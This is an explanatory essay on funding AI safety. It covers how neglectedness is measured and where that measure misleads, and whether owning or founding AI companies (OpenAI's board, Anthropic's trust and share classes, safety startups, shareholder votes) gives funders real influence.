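Independent testers could also be short of money even if the ratio improved. If the developers spent another $5 billion on their own safety teams, the ratio would improve a great deal, but the testers would have no more money and might find it harder to hire people. A grant to the testers could then be worth more, because the public would still need someone independent to check the developers' work.

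## How is neglectedness measured, and when does the measure mislead?

Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made neglectedness one of three criteria for choosing causes in the project that later became Coefficient Giving. The other two were a problem's importance and its tractability (how easy it is to make progress), according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

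### How the three factors multiply

Karnofsky applied the criteria informally. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gave tractability a mathematical meaning. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* then set out all three as quantities, under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness:

- Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
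- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that comes from one extra dollar.

When a donor multiplies them, the percentages cancel:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 10,000 lives, so solving 1% of it would save 100. Suppose also that a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.2% of the problem. If donors now spend $50 million a year on it, another $1 million is a 2% increase and would save 100 × 0.2 × 2 = 40 lives. If they were already spending $500 million, the same $1 million would be a 0.2% increase and would save four lives.

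When the factors are defined this exactly, their product equals the expected good. But Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that most people probably rate each factor by impression instead, which makes it easy to count the same advantage twice. A donor who calls a problem tractable because a dollar goes far there has already taken its neglectedness into account, and shouldn't raise the problem's score again for being neglected.

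### How fast does the value of a dollar fall?

In the example, ten times as much spending made the next dollar worth a tenth as much. This is true only if a 1% increase solves the same share of the problem at either budget. Benefits then grow with the logarithm of spending:

B(x) = k ln(x)

Here x is the amount spent and k is a constant that reflects how important and how solvable the problem is. The value of the marginal dollar is the slope of this curve:

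B′(x) = k/x

Each doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, but costs twice as much as the doubling before it.

Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this pattern in research and in lobbying for a range of policies. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. On average, solving the expensive ones does no more good than solving the cheap ones. If people start with the cheapest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion, and each group of ten has about the same benefit.

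Some evidence fits the pattern. Cotton-Barratt notes that new drugs have accumulated at a roughly steady rate in the United States while research spending has grown exponentially, though there may be other explanations. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic growth in mature fields and growth with the square root of resources in young ones. The study counted first-rate contributors to a field, which may be a poor measure of progress. If benefits grow with the square root, the marginal dollar is worth k/√x and loses value more slowly than under logarithmic growth.

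Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to a forecast of over $1 billion in 2026. The table shows how that increase would affect the value of its marginal dollar if nothing else changed.

| How benefits grow | Value of the marginal dollar | 2026 value compared with 2024 | Rise in k that would offset the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
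| With the logarithm of spending | k/x | 17% | 6.0 times |
| With the square root of spending | k/√x | 41% | 2.4 times |
| In proportion to spending | k | 100% | None needed |

The 17% applies to the last dollar. If returns are logarithmic, the average dollar of the $832 million increase is worth 36% as much as a dollar was in 2024.

These percentages depend on what x includes. The formula covers all the effort on a problem, and Coefficient is only one funder. If everyone else had spent a constant $500 million a year, the total would have risen from $668 million to $1.5 billion, and the marginal dollar would have kept 45% of its value. Counting all the money ever spent may also make more sense, because research results accumulate. Coefficient had given $330 million by 2023. Adding these commitments makes its running total rise by a factor of 3.7 between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026,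 so the marginal dollar would keep 27% of its value.

### What could offset the fall?

The calculation holds k fixed, and Coefficient believes that circumstances have changed. Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for spending more now:

- Many experts, and the head of its AI grantmaking, think that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive sooner than they used to expect.
- It expects other donors to arrive with a lot of money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

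Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, also wrote in March that new technologies and earlier investments in staff were producing more good opportunities (Coefficient Giving).

A shorter timeline can greatly raise the value of some work. If a project helps only if transformative AI arrives within three years, and a donor's estimate of that probability rises from 10% to 30%, the project becomes three times as valuable. That more than offsets the fall under square-root returns, but makes up only half of it under logarithmic returns. The same change in the estimate lowers the value of slow projects, such as a doctoral programme whose graduates start work in five years.

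Higher stakes are a weaker reason to think k has risen. Coefficient was funding this work in 2024 because it already thought the stakes were enormous, so k rises only if they now look larger than they did then. Coefficient says it still turns down many good proposals, which suggests that its marginal grant is still far from worthless. But it doesn't seem to have published an estimate of what that grant achieves, so outsiders can't check whether k has risen sixfold, twofold or not at all.

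### When a small budget is a bad sign

Neglectedness is a reason to favour a problem only if returns to spending diminish. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives the example of a problem on which every dollar achieves the same amount. A 1% increase in a $500 million budget is ten times as much money as a 1% increase in a $50 million budget, so it solves ten times as much of the problem. Tractability is then ten times higher at the larger budget and neglectedness is ten times lower, so the two cancel. A donor who looked only at neglectedness would prefer the smaller budget, even though a dollar achieves the same at either.

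One proposal is to replace neglectedness with "leverage", which is the progress from the next dollar divided by the average progress per dollar over the whole cost of a solution. If solving a problem would take $10 billion, the average is 1% of the problem for each $100 million. If the next $100 million would solve 3%, leverage is 3. Under constant returns, leverage is always 1, however little anyone has spent. Leverage is more accurate than neglectedness, but a donor has to know what a complete solution would cost to calculate it, and nobody knows that for AI safety.

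In a very young field, each additional dollar may even achieve more than the one before. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, came to this view after looking at animal welfare problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of bait fish. Anyone who starts on such a problem has to learn the subject without teachers, build an organisation out of beginners and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Funders of established kinds of charity avoid most of these difficulties.

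Suppose a new AI testing group must spend $3 million on equipment and senior staff before it can test anything, and can then test four models for each further $1 million. A $1 million donation would pay for no tests, while $5 million would pay for eight. One reader of Šimčikas's post therefore suggested judging neglectedness by the size of the investment a donor is ready to make. In the same discussion, Šimčikas noted that the formula fails completely for a brand-new cause, because any sum is an infinite percentage increase on zero.

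Returns can also increase when projects support each other. Donny Feng argues on the EA Forum that diminishing returns are a good assumption for work that comes in independent pieces, such as giving out malaria bed nets. AI policy projects depend more on each other. A law that requires safety tests does little if nobody can run them, and a testing laboratory has less influence if no law requires developers to use it. Whichever comes first may look like a poor investment until someone pays for the other.

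### Which effort should count?

How neglected a problem looks depends first on how it is defined. If someone divides AI safety into 100 equal parts, each part looks 100 times as neglected as the whole but is also a hundredth of the size, so the value of additional money is unchanged. A donor who compares one part's budget with the importance of the whole field will overestimate how much good funding that part would do. 80,000 Hours warns that anyone with a motive can make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. To guard against this, it uses the same definition for scale and neglectedness.

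A narrow definition can still reveal neglected solutions to a well-funded problem, but a donor needs to know the field well to find them. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Amber Dawn, 2023) gives the example of nuclear war. Many people try to prevent it, but few work on how to produce food during a nuclear winter, which could save a great many lives if prevention failed. The paper's other example, preserving rainforests as a neglected answer to climate change, was probably wrong, because nature conservation is among the best-funded areas of climate philanthropy.

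AE Studio, a software company of about 150 people, has a team that looks for neglected directions in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. The team starts from the company's experience with devices that connect brains to computers. Few safety researchers have that background, so the company might see possibilities that they miss, but it might also be trying ideas that better-informed people rejected.

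Work can also go uncounted because it goes by another name. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Few institutes study how to prevent it, but much of the progress probably comes from biomedical researchers working on something else. Engineers who make commercial chatbots more reliable may likewise contribute to AI safety without being counted. If total safety spending in 2026 is $4.8 billion, the high estimate that includes companies and governments, then with logarithmic returns an extra dollar is worth only 39% as much as it would be if philanthropy's $1.85 billion were the total.

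Leaving this indirect effort out of the neglectedness estimate causes an error only if the solvability estimate leaves it out too. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, then lowers its estimate of solvability, because doubling a small direct effort adds little where others are already trying most of the promising ideas.

Finally, a method may attract little money because it doesn't work. 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only when other people ignore a problem for bad reasons, and suggests asking why companies, governments and other donors haven't dealt with it. The most encouraging answer is that they don't value the result. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who cares ten times as much about future generations as the average person does should expect to find opportunities ten times as good by their own standards.

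Campaigns to halt AI development show how hard it is to apply this test. McAleese's list includes only 45 full-time-equivalent staff at four groups that have called for a pause or a ban on the most advanced systems, and the headcount doesn't show why there are so few. Funders may have avoided these groups because they fear controversy or because the law limits charities' lobbying, in which case an extra campaigner could be unusually valuable. But an extra campaigner may achieve as little as the last one if funders stayed away because they concluded that no government will agree to a halt.

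### Opponents' spending

The k/x formula doesn't account for opponents. On many problems, such as malaria, nobody is working for the other side, but people who want stricter AI laws face opponents with money.

In a simple contest model, each side's influence equals its share of the total spending. If a group spends x and its opponents spend y, the group's influence is

x / (x + y)

and each extra dollar adds about y / (x + y)² to it. Suppose a group has $20 million, as much as Anthropic said it had given to Public First Action, and its opponents have $125 million, the sum that Leading the Future claimed to have raised in 2025. Another $1 million raises the group's influence by about 0.6 percentage points. If the group already had $100 million, the same $1 million would add about 0.25 points.

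| Group's money | Opponents' money | Group's influence | Gain from another $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20M | $20M | 50.0% | 1.22 points |
| $20M | $125M | 13.8% | 0.59 points |
| $20M | $500M | 3.8% | 0.18 points |
| $100M | $125M | 44.4% | 0.25 points |

If neglectedness means how little money a group has, a group with $20 million is equally neglected whatever its opponents spend. But in this model, another $1 million helps the group more than six times as much when its opponents spend $20 million as when they spend $500 million. The group's next dollar becomes more valuable as its opponents' spending rises to match its own, then less valuable as their spending rises further. A badly outspent group may therefore be a good opportunity for a donor or a hopeless one.

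The model is illustrative. No one seems to have fitted it to AI policy, and it estimates a share of influence, not the probability that a law will pass. In the model, every dollar is equally effective, although those who spent money against Alex Bores gained little from it.

It also assumes that opponents don't respond. If they added $6.25 million for every extra $1 million on the group's side, the ratio would stay at 20 to 125 and the group would gain nothing. Opponents are likely to respond to some extent, as they did in the Bores race.

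### Is AI safety still neglected?

Part of this dispute is about what "neglected" means. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the EA Forum, distinguishes how few resources a cause receives from whether it receives fewer than it should. AI safety, for example, receives far more money than it used to but may still receive much less than it should. Some people also call work neglected when they value its results more than other funders do.

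80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where a tenfold increase in spending lowers the score by two points. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6, and one that receives $10 billion scores 2. The table places AI safety on that scale.

| What counts as effort on AI safety | Amount | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Rough total for 2022 | $300M | 5.0 |
| Manifund's funders, 2025 | $566M | 4.5 |
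| Manifund's funders, 2026 (mostly forecasts) | $1.85B | 3.5 |
| Philanthropy, governments and companies, 2026 (high estimate) | $4.8B | 2.6 |
| McAleese's headcount, 2025 | 1,100 FTEs | 5.9 |

When money and staff give different neglectedness scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because that is where most of the resources are. By this measure, AI safety's score has fallen by about 1.5 points since 2022, which corresponds to a sixfold increase in money. That drop is well below the four-point difference in total scores (a factor of 100) that 80,000 Hours requires before it is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another.

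The total for 2022 comes from a 2023 online discussion in which effective altruists asked what it would look like for AI safety to stop being neglected. Some compared it with climate change or national defence, and said a problem is no longer neglected when governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, tens of thousands of people work on strategy and laws, and many others contribute because it is their job. AI safety is still very far from this standard.

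Others asked when someone choosing where to work should stop favouring AI safety by default. One way to answer is to compare it with another problem, such as biological catastrophe, on which they estimated the world was spending about $1 billion a year. If returns are logarithmic and AI safety is ten times as important and tractable, an extra dollar is worth the same in both fields when AI safety receives $10 billion a year, or $2 billion if it is only twice as important and tractable.

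The 2026 forecast of $1.85 billion is close to the lower figure. A donor who thinks AI safety matters ten times as much as biological risks should still prefer AI safety by a factor of about five, while a donor who thinks it matters twice as much should be almost indifferent. This assumes that spending on biological risks has stayed at $1 billion, although Coefficient alone has since increased its biosecurity grants by more than $100 million. The two donors could agree on every figure for AI spending and still disagree about whether AI safety is neglected.

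A few people in the discussion wanted to count AI safety as neglected until researchers had solutions that would be ready in time. Others objected that the chance of success belongs under tractability. If neglectedness included that chance, a hopeless problem would stay neglected no matter how much anyone spent.

Berger used the criterion in a September 2026 interview, when Smith asked him why Coefficient didn't give more to protect American democracy (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Berger said it gives something, but not more, partly because the subject is "not as neglected" as problems elsewhere that fewer groups work on. He called the treatment of farm animals "really neglected".

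Berger made a different case for funding AI safety. He argued that governments move too slowly to build technical expertise in time, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He said that Redwood Research and similar organisations would clearly not exist without philanthropy. This argument depends on who else would pay, so it can still hold after total funding has grown sixfold.

Neglectedness is a stronger reason for some grants than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, so philanthropists who fund similar research may pay for work that would have happened anyway. The case is stronger for outside investigations of companies' failures, which few companies want to fund themselves. Coefficient also applies the criterion within the field, saying it wants to make progress on the most important and neglected problems in preparing for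 transformative AI.

Berger gave no figures for democracy or farm animals, so his comparison is hard to check. 80,000 Hours estimates that less than $100 million a year is spent against factory farming, though that figure may be out of date. By that estimate, AI safety receives at least 18 times as much money, so a donor who gives more to AI safety must believe that it is much more important or more tractable. Berger's belief that AI "might shape everything" is a claim about importance.

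### Should donors estimate cost-effectiveness directly?

Some critics would drop neglectedness altogether. A contributor to the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* called the concept, with deliberate exaggeration, a "disaster" for effective altruism. The contributor argued that existing spending is only a clue to tractability, because if many people have already looked at a cause, the best ideas have probably been taken. On this view, the clue may help someone scan thousands of possible causes, but for a cause people already know well, it is better to ask what another dollar would do now.

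In *Evaluation frameworks*, Dickens (2016) makes a similar argument about choosing between projects within a cause. He recommends estimating a project's marginal impact and considering how strong the evidence for the estimate is.

Suppose a donor is considering a $2 million grant that would let an AI testing laboratory test four more models. In the past, one test in four has found a serious flaw, and developers have fixed half of the flaws found. The donor can expect the grant to lead to half a fixed flaw (4 × 1/4 × 1/2), at a cost of $4 million per fixed flaw. This calculation doesn't use the total budget for AI safety or assume that returns to spending are logarithmic. A donor could estimate the effect of buying shares in a developer the same way, although the chain of events is longer.

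This method needs evidence that often doesn't exist. If tests find flaws half as often as the donor thinks, and developers fix them half as often, the cost rises to $16 million per flaw. 80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates make sense where good data exist, and offers its framework for cases where they don't. Its examples of such cases are political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing, and original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. A large share of AI safety funding goes to these two activities.

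The direct method still requires the donor to find out who else funds testing and how much they plan to give. If another funder would have paid for the same four tests, the $2 million fixes no additional flaws.

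## Can founding or funding a company buy influence over AI?

Someone who wants an AI developer to behave differently can also buy part of it. Several people who fund AI safety research have bought shares in developers, and others have founded companies of their own. Ownership can bring four kinds of influence:

- Cash gives an investor leverage when a company needs money and may accept conditions to get it.
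- Votes and board seats let the holder help choose or remove the people in charge.
- Information about a company's plans lets an investor object before a decision is final.
- A hearing is the chance to persuade managers who have no duty to agree.

Anthropic's growth shows how poorly most of these sources of influence last. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, so a single large investor mattered. In 2026 it raised $65 billion in one round at a valuation of $965 billion (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). The first round was 0.2% of that size. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still held about $131 billion, according to Zvi, so it could easily do without any one philanthropist's money.

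The largest investors haven't received general votes either. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, but it and Google receive shares that carry no general vote. Their leverage comes from supplying computing, and a foundation has nothing comparable to sell. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses all of it. When Microsoft agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

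Early investors' information advantage also shrinks once a company is listed, because it has to publish its accounts and can't freely share its secrets with favoured shareholders. Their ability to get a hearing may last longest, since it depends more on their credibility than on how many shares they hold.

### OpenAI's board

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, in a deal that gave the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation said at the time that it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. Neither the foundation nor its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, own a stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

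The grant money soon stopped mattering, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, 33 times as much. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it the same year.

In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying they had lost confidence in him. They had the legal power to do so and no duty to increase shareholders' profits. But Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff pressed them to reverse the decision, and Altman returned five days later, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Nearly all the staff, many of whom owned valuable equity, had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted against Altman, then left the board.

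The 2017 grant deserves little credit or blame for that vote, because Toner's seat didn't come with it. The episode does show that a board seat gives much less influence when employees can quit and suppliers can stop supplying the company, since the directors could remove the chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for his replacement.

The attempt also seems to have left OpenAI's critics weaker than before. The law professor Jesse Fried and others call this kind of outcome the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. Fortune (2026) reported that people appointed to guard a mission may harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, but Fried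 argues that the change doesn't solve the problem.

### Anthropic's first investors

Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), led Anthropic's $124 million round, and Moskovitz also invested. Tuna later said they invested before it was clear that such companies would make money.

Anthropic's early board included Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy. He left the board in 2024 after about three years. Safety funders therefore had someone on the board while Anthropic was small, though nothing public shows which decisions he changed.

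Tallinn has since put little faith in arrangements of this kind. After OpenAI's board crisis, he said it showed how fragile voluntary governance schemes were, and that the world shouldn't rely on them. Manifund reports that his current priorities for grants include speed limits for AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. All of these would restrict Anthropic along with its competitors. He has also promised at least $5 million towards an SFF prize for frontier developers that let outsiders, with help from rival companies, inspect their security before they deploy a model. These commitments suggest he doesn't think owning part of a careful company is enough.

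One investor declined Anthropic's invitation to join its first funding round, at a valuation of $1 billion. The investor didn't want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited several people known for worrying about AI risk, and the investor suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. Those who accepted would have had no votes, because the investment went through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold the shares, whose manager would vote on everyone's behalf. Anthropic said this was common among startups, but the investor pointed out that some vehicles pass the votes through to their investors.

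The investor first described this refusal in public in 2023, two years after the round, so there is only a later account of the motive. Others have disputed whether it made any difference:

- Someone who invests a small sum could say publicly that it is no endorsement. Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, and its founders would be just as rich.
- Critics reply that early investors are harder to replace than later ones, and that respected names helped Anthropic recruit its first researchers. They also think that a company would keep an investor who criticised it out of later rounds.

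The critics have the better case on recruitment, because a company with few employees and no product has little to offer recruits besides its reputation. They are probably right about later funding rounds too, but that matters less if the shares carried no votes.

FTX put in far more, paying $500 million, four times the entire first round, for a stake of roughly 8%. But Anthropic gave it non-voting shares and no board seat. After FTX collapsed, the managers of its bankruptcy sold most of the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment, and sold the rest later that year. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had presented himself as a supporter of AI safety, but the managers had to get the best price for creditors, whatever the buyers thought about safety. A funder who hopes to exert influence through a stake has to be able to keep it.

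### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and chose a different structure for their own company. They created a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic and gave it the right to elect some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust has five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special share, called Class T, which pays no dividends.

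Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at first choose one of the company's five directors, and was to choose two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). It also had a right to advance notice of certain important decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board.

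The trust soon lost that majority, when Jay Kreps, one of its directors, stepped down in May. By the count of Kingston, a business ethics professor, this left the trust and the stockholders with three directors each. He also found only three trustees instead of five: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, the foreign-policy expert Richard Fontaine and the economist Ben Bernanke. In 2023 the trustees had included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's safety team. Kingston worried that no one on the trust now specialised in keeping AI systems under human control.

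Anthropic now divides power among five classes of shares, as it explained in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading that November at a valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion, according to allAfrica's *Could Donated AI Wealth Plug SA's HIV Spending Gap?*.

| Share class | Holder | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes directors for a majority of the board's seats |
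| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | Casts 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees | Votes on a few special matters |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% of the total between them |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | No general vote |

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It can only replace directors, and the new board might then dismiss him. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove any employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, still thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there.

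Before the prospectus, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a more basic objection, that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had kept the details private. The prospectus answers part of this. Zvi reads it as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that. He also thinks the trustees are better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety.

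The founders decide by majority, so any four of the seven control the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Outsiders have less than the remaining 49.9%, because each founder also owns more than 240 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, Anthropic will elect its directors in three groups for three-year terms (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). An outsider would then need to win at least two elections to take over the board. Anthropic has set up a board committee on safety and risk, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

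The structure protects Anthropic's managers equally well from investors who want more profit and investors who want more caution. A philanthropist who bought $1 billion of Class A shares at the listing would own about 0.07% of the company and could not realistically change a decision by voting. The trust could matter a great deal if its members disagreed with the founders, but no one has seen it test its power against them.

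### Does a safety-minded frontier company help?

Founders get control that later investors can't buy. Anthropic's seven founders gave up jobs at OpenAI for that control, and the case for their decision depends on three benefits.

One advantage of working inside a frontier company is access to the most capable models. Many worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, and the large developers publish some of their findings late or never, so an outside researcher may be studying a problem that people inside have already solved. One member of the field estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic employed most of the available safety research talent, adjusted for skill. This helps if Anthropic uses these researchers well, but a mistake in its research priorities would also affect most of the field.

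A careful company may also set norms that competitors copy. Anthropic published a policy that tied further development to safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted less strict policies of their own. In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Within days, Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI probably would not have made that promise so quickly without a competitor of similar size.

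The third benefit is a voice in policy. Legislators can't easily dismiss a company that builds AI as ignorant when it warns about the technology. Anthropic has also had money to spend on politics, including $20 million for Public First Action. But the government has not always welcomed Anthropic's views, and in 2026 the US administration designated the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute with the defence department.

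Opponents argue that another frontier company speeds up the AI race. Anthropic was founded out of concern about AI but is now among the companies advancing it fastest. It gave Amazon and Google a second way to compete with OpenAI and Microsoft, and it gave customers another supplier. Zvi reports that Anthropic's business plan now depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to rivals if this fails. Nobody can say how much Anthropic sped up the race, because Amazon and Google would have spent heavily on AI without it.

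Opponents also point to Anthropic's weakened commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its prospectus, Anthropic similarly says it would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry.

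Competitors mostly adopted measures that required little sacrifice, such as publishing a policy or admitting evaluators. A unilateral pause would have required a far larger sacrifice from Anthropic, and it withdrew its promise to pause when competition increased. Anthropic says it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which is some evidence that it will accept larger sacrifices. But a temporary delay is easier to bear than an open-ended pause, and outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up.

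Anthropic's record is an even weaker argument for founding a company in 2026. Anthropic could start with $124 million. A newcomer would need billions of dollars from investors who have less reason to leave control with the founders, and it would enter a market where Anthropic already makes the same case.

### Companies that sell safety

Some investors back companies whose products are meant to make AI safer. Such a company might test models, protect them from theft or help developers understand how they work. Its investors only have to preserve its aims, not change them. Sales can also pay for growth that would otherwise need a new grant every year.

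Macroscopic, the Swiss funder, makes for-profit investments alongside its grants. Ordinary investors also back companies in this field. In 2025 Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the inside of AI models, raised $50 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and joined by Anthropic.

That round illustrates two difficulties. First, if venture capitalists will fund a company, a philanthropist's money may add nothing. Second, safety companies get customers and investment from the developers their products are supposed to check. A testing company that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. A company's owners can also sell it to a buyer who then decides what its staff work on, as happened when the networking company Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested AI systems for security flaws, in 2024.

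Philanthropic investment therefore makes the most sense for a product that customers will eventually pay for but that venture capitalists consider too slow or too small. Work that no customer wants, such as publishing a developer's failures, is less suited to investment and probably needs grants indefinitely.

### Shareholder proposals

Investors in listed companies can put a proposal to a shareholder vote. Under the US rules that applied to the votes below, someone who had owned $2,000 of a company's shares for three years could submit one. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they pass.

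Several shareholder proposals on AI have attracted substantial support, although all four described here failed. In 2024 about 43% of votes at Netflix and more than 37% at Apple favoured reports on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. The AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions, had proposed both. At Microsoft in December 2023, about 21% of votes backed a report on misinformation produced with AI. At Amazon in 2024, about 10% backed a board committee to oversee the technology.

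None of the shareholder proposals called for a company to stop or delay a model. They called mainly for disclosure, which large pension funds can support without taking a position on how dangerous AI is. A proposal that fails with 40% support can still worry managers, because it shows that some of their largest shareholders are dissatisfied.

Shareholders' votes count for less where founders hold special shares. If 80% of the ordinary votes at Anthropic, which make up 49.9% of the total, favoured a proposal that the founders opposed, it would have only about 40% support, even if the founders owned no ordinary shares. Mark Zuckerberg has majority control of Meta in much the same way. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years while the company resisted them, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns, according to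 The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The activists had identified a real risk to their investment, but Meta acted because of litigation rather than their proposals.

The number of shares makes little difference to any of this. An investor with 100 shares gets no better hearing than an investor with one, while someone with expertise and a coalition of larger shareholders may get a meeting. (Whether buying listed shares affects a company's finances is a separate question, which belongs with the comparison of grants and investments.)

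### When a funder owns a stake

A funder who owns part of a developer profits when it does well. That creates a conflict of interest if the same funder pays for research on the developer's failures or for campaigns to regulate it. Tallinn and Moskovitz both took on this conflict when they invested in Anthropic.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes that they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and dispel the perception of a conflict. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November.

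The move ended the couple's personal profit, but some conflict of interest remained. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that money from the stake had supported METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models, through foundations connected to Moskovitz. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claims without verifying them. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought no personal benefit. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said the shares had not gone to Coefficient. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

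Bass's account describes a possible route for the money but doesn't establish that METR softened a finding. The size of the stake explains why people ask. Forbes put it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, worth up to $7.7 billion at the $965 billion valuation. If a new law reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, the holder could lose up to $770 million, more than twice what Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. A foundation could support such a law anyway, but outsiders would find it hard to know whether the possible loss had influenced its choice.

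Personal ties make suspicion easier. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.

On 22 October 2026 Coefficient announced a policy for its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, will donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets, so that their AI policy funding stays independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. Coefficient expects to make several such investments over the coming years, although grants will remain its main method, according to Manifund. AMF says Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

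Under this policy, Coefficient gives up some influence along with the profit. If AMF receives the shares, it also receives any votes that come with them, and a malaria charity has no particular expertise in AI. Coefficient can still set conditions before it invests, when a young company needs the cash, and the company may still share information with it and listen to its views. That is probably enough for a company that already sells a safety product, but it would be a poor way to restrain a frontier developer, where the investor would need lasting control.

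The separation isn't complete either. Coefficient is one of AMF's largest donors. In August 2026 it provided $212 million of a $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest grant it had ever made (Coefficient Giving (2026)). If AMF's donated shares rose by $100 million, Coefficient might decide AMF needed less support and spend the difference elsewhere. Coefficient could prevent this by committing to ignore the shares when it sets AMF's grants.

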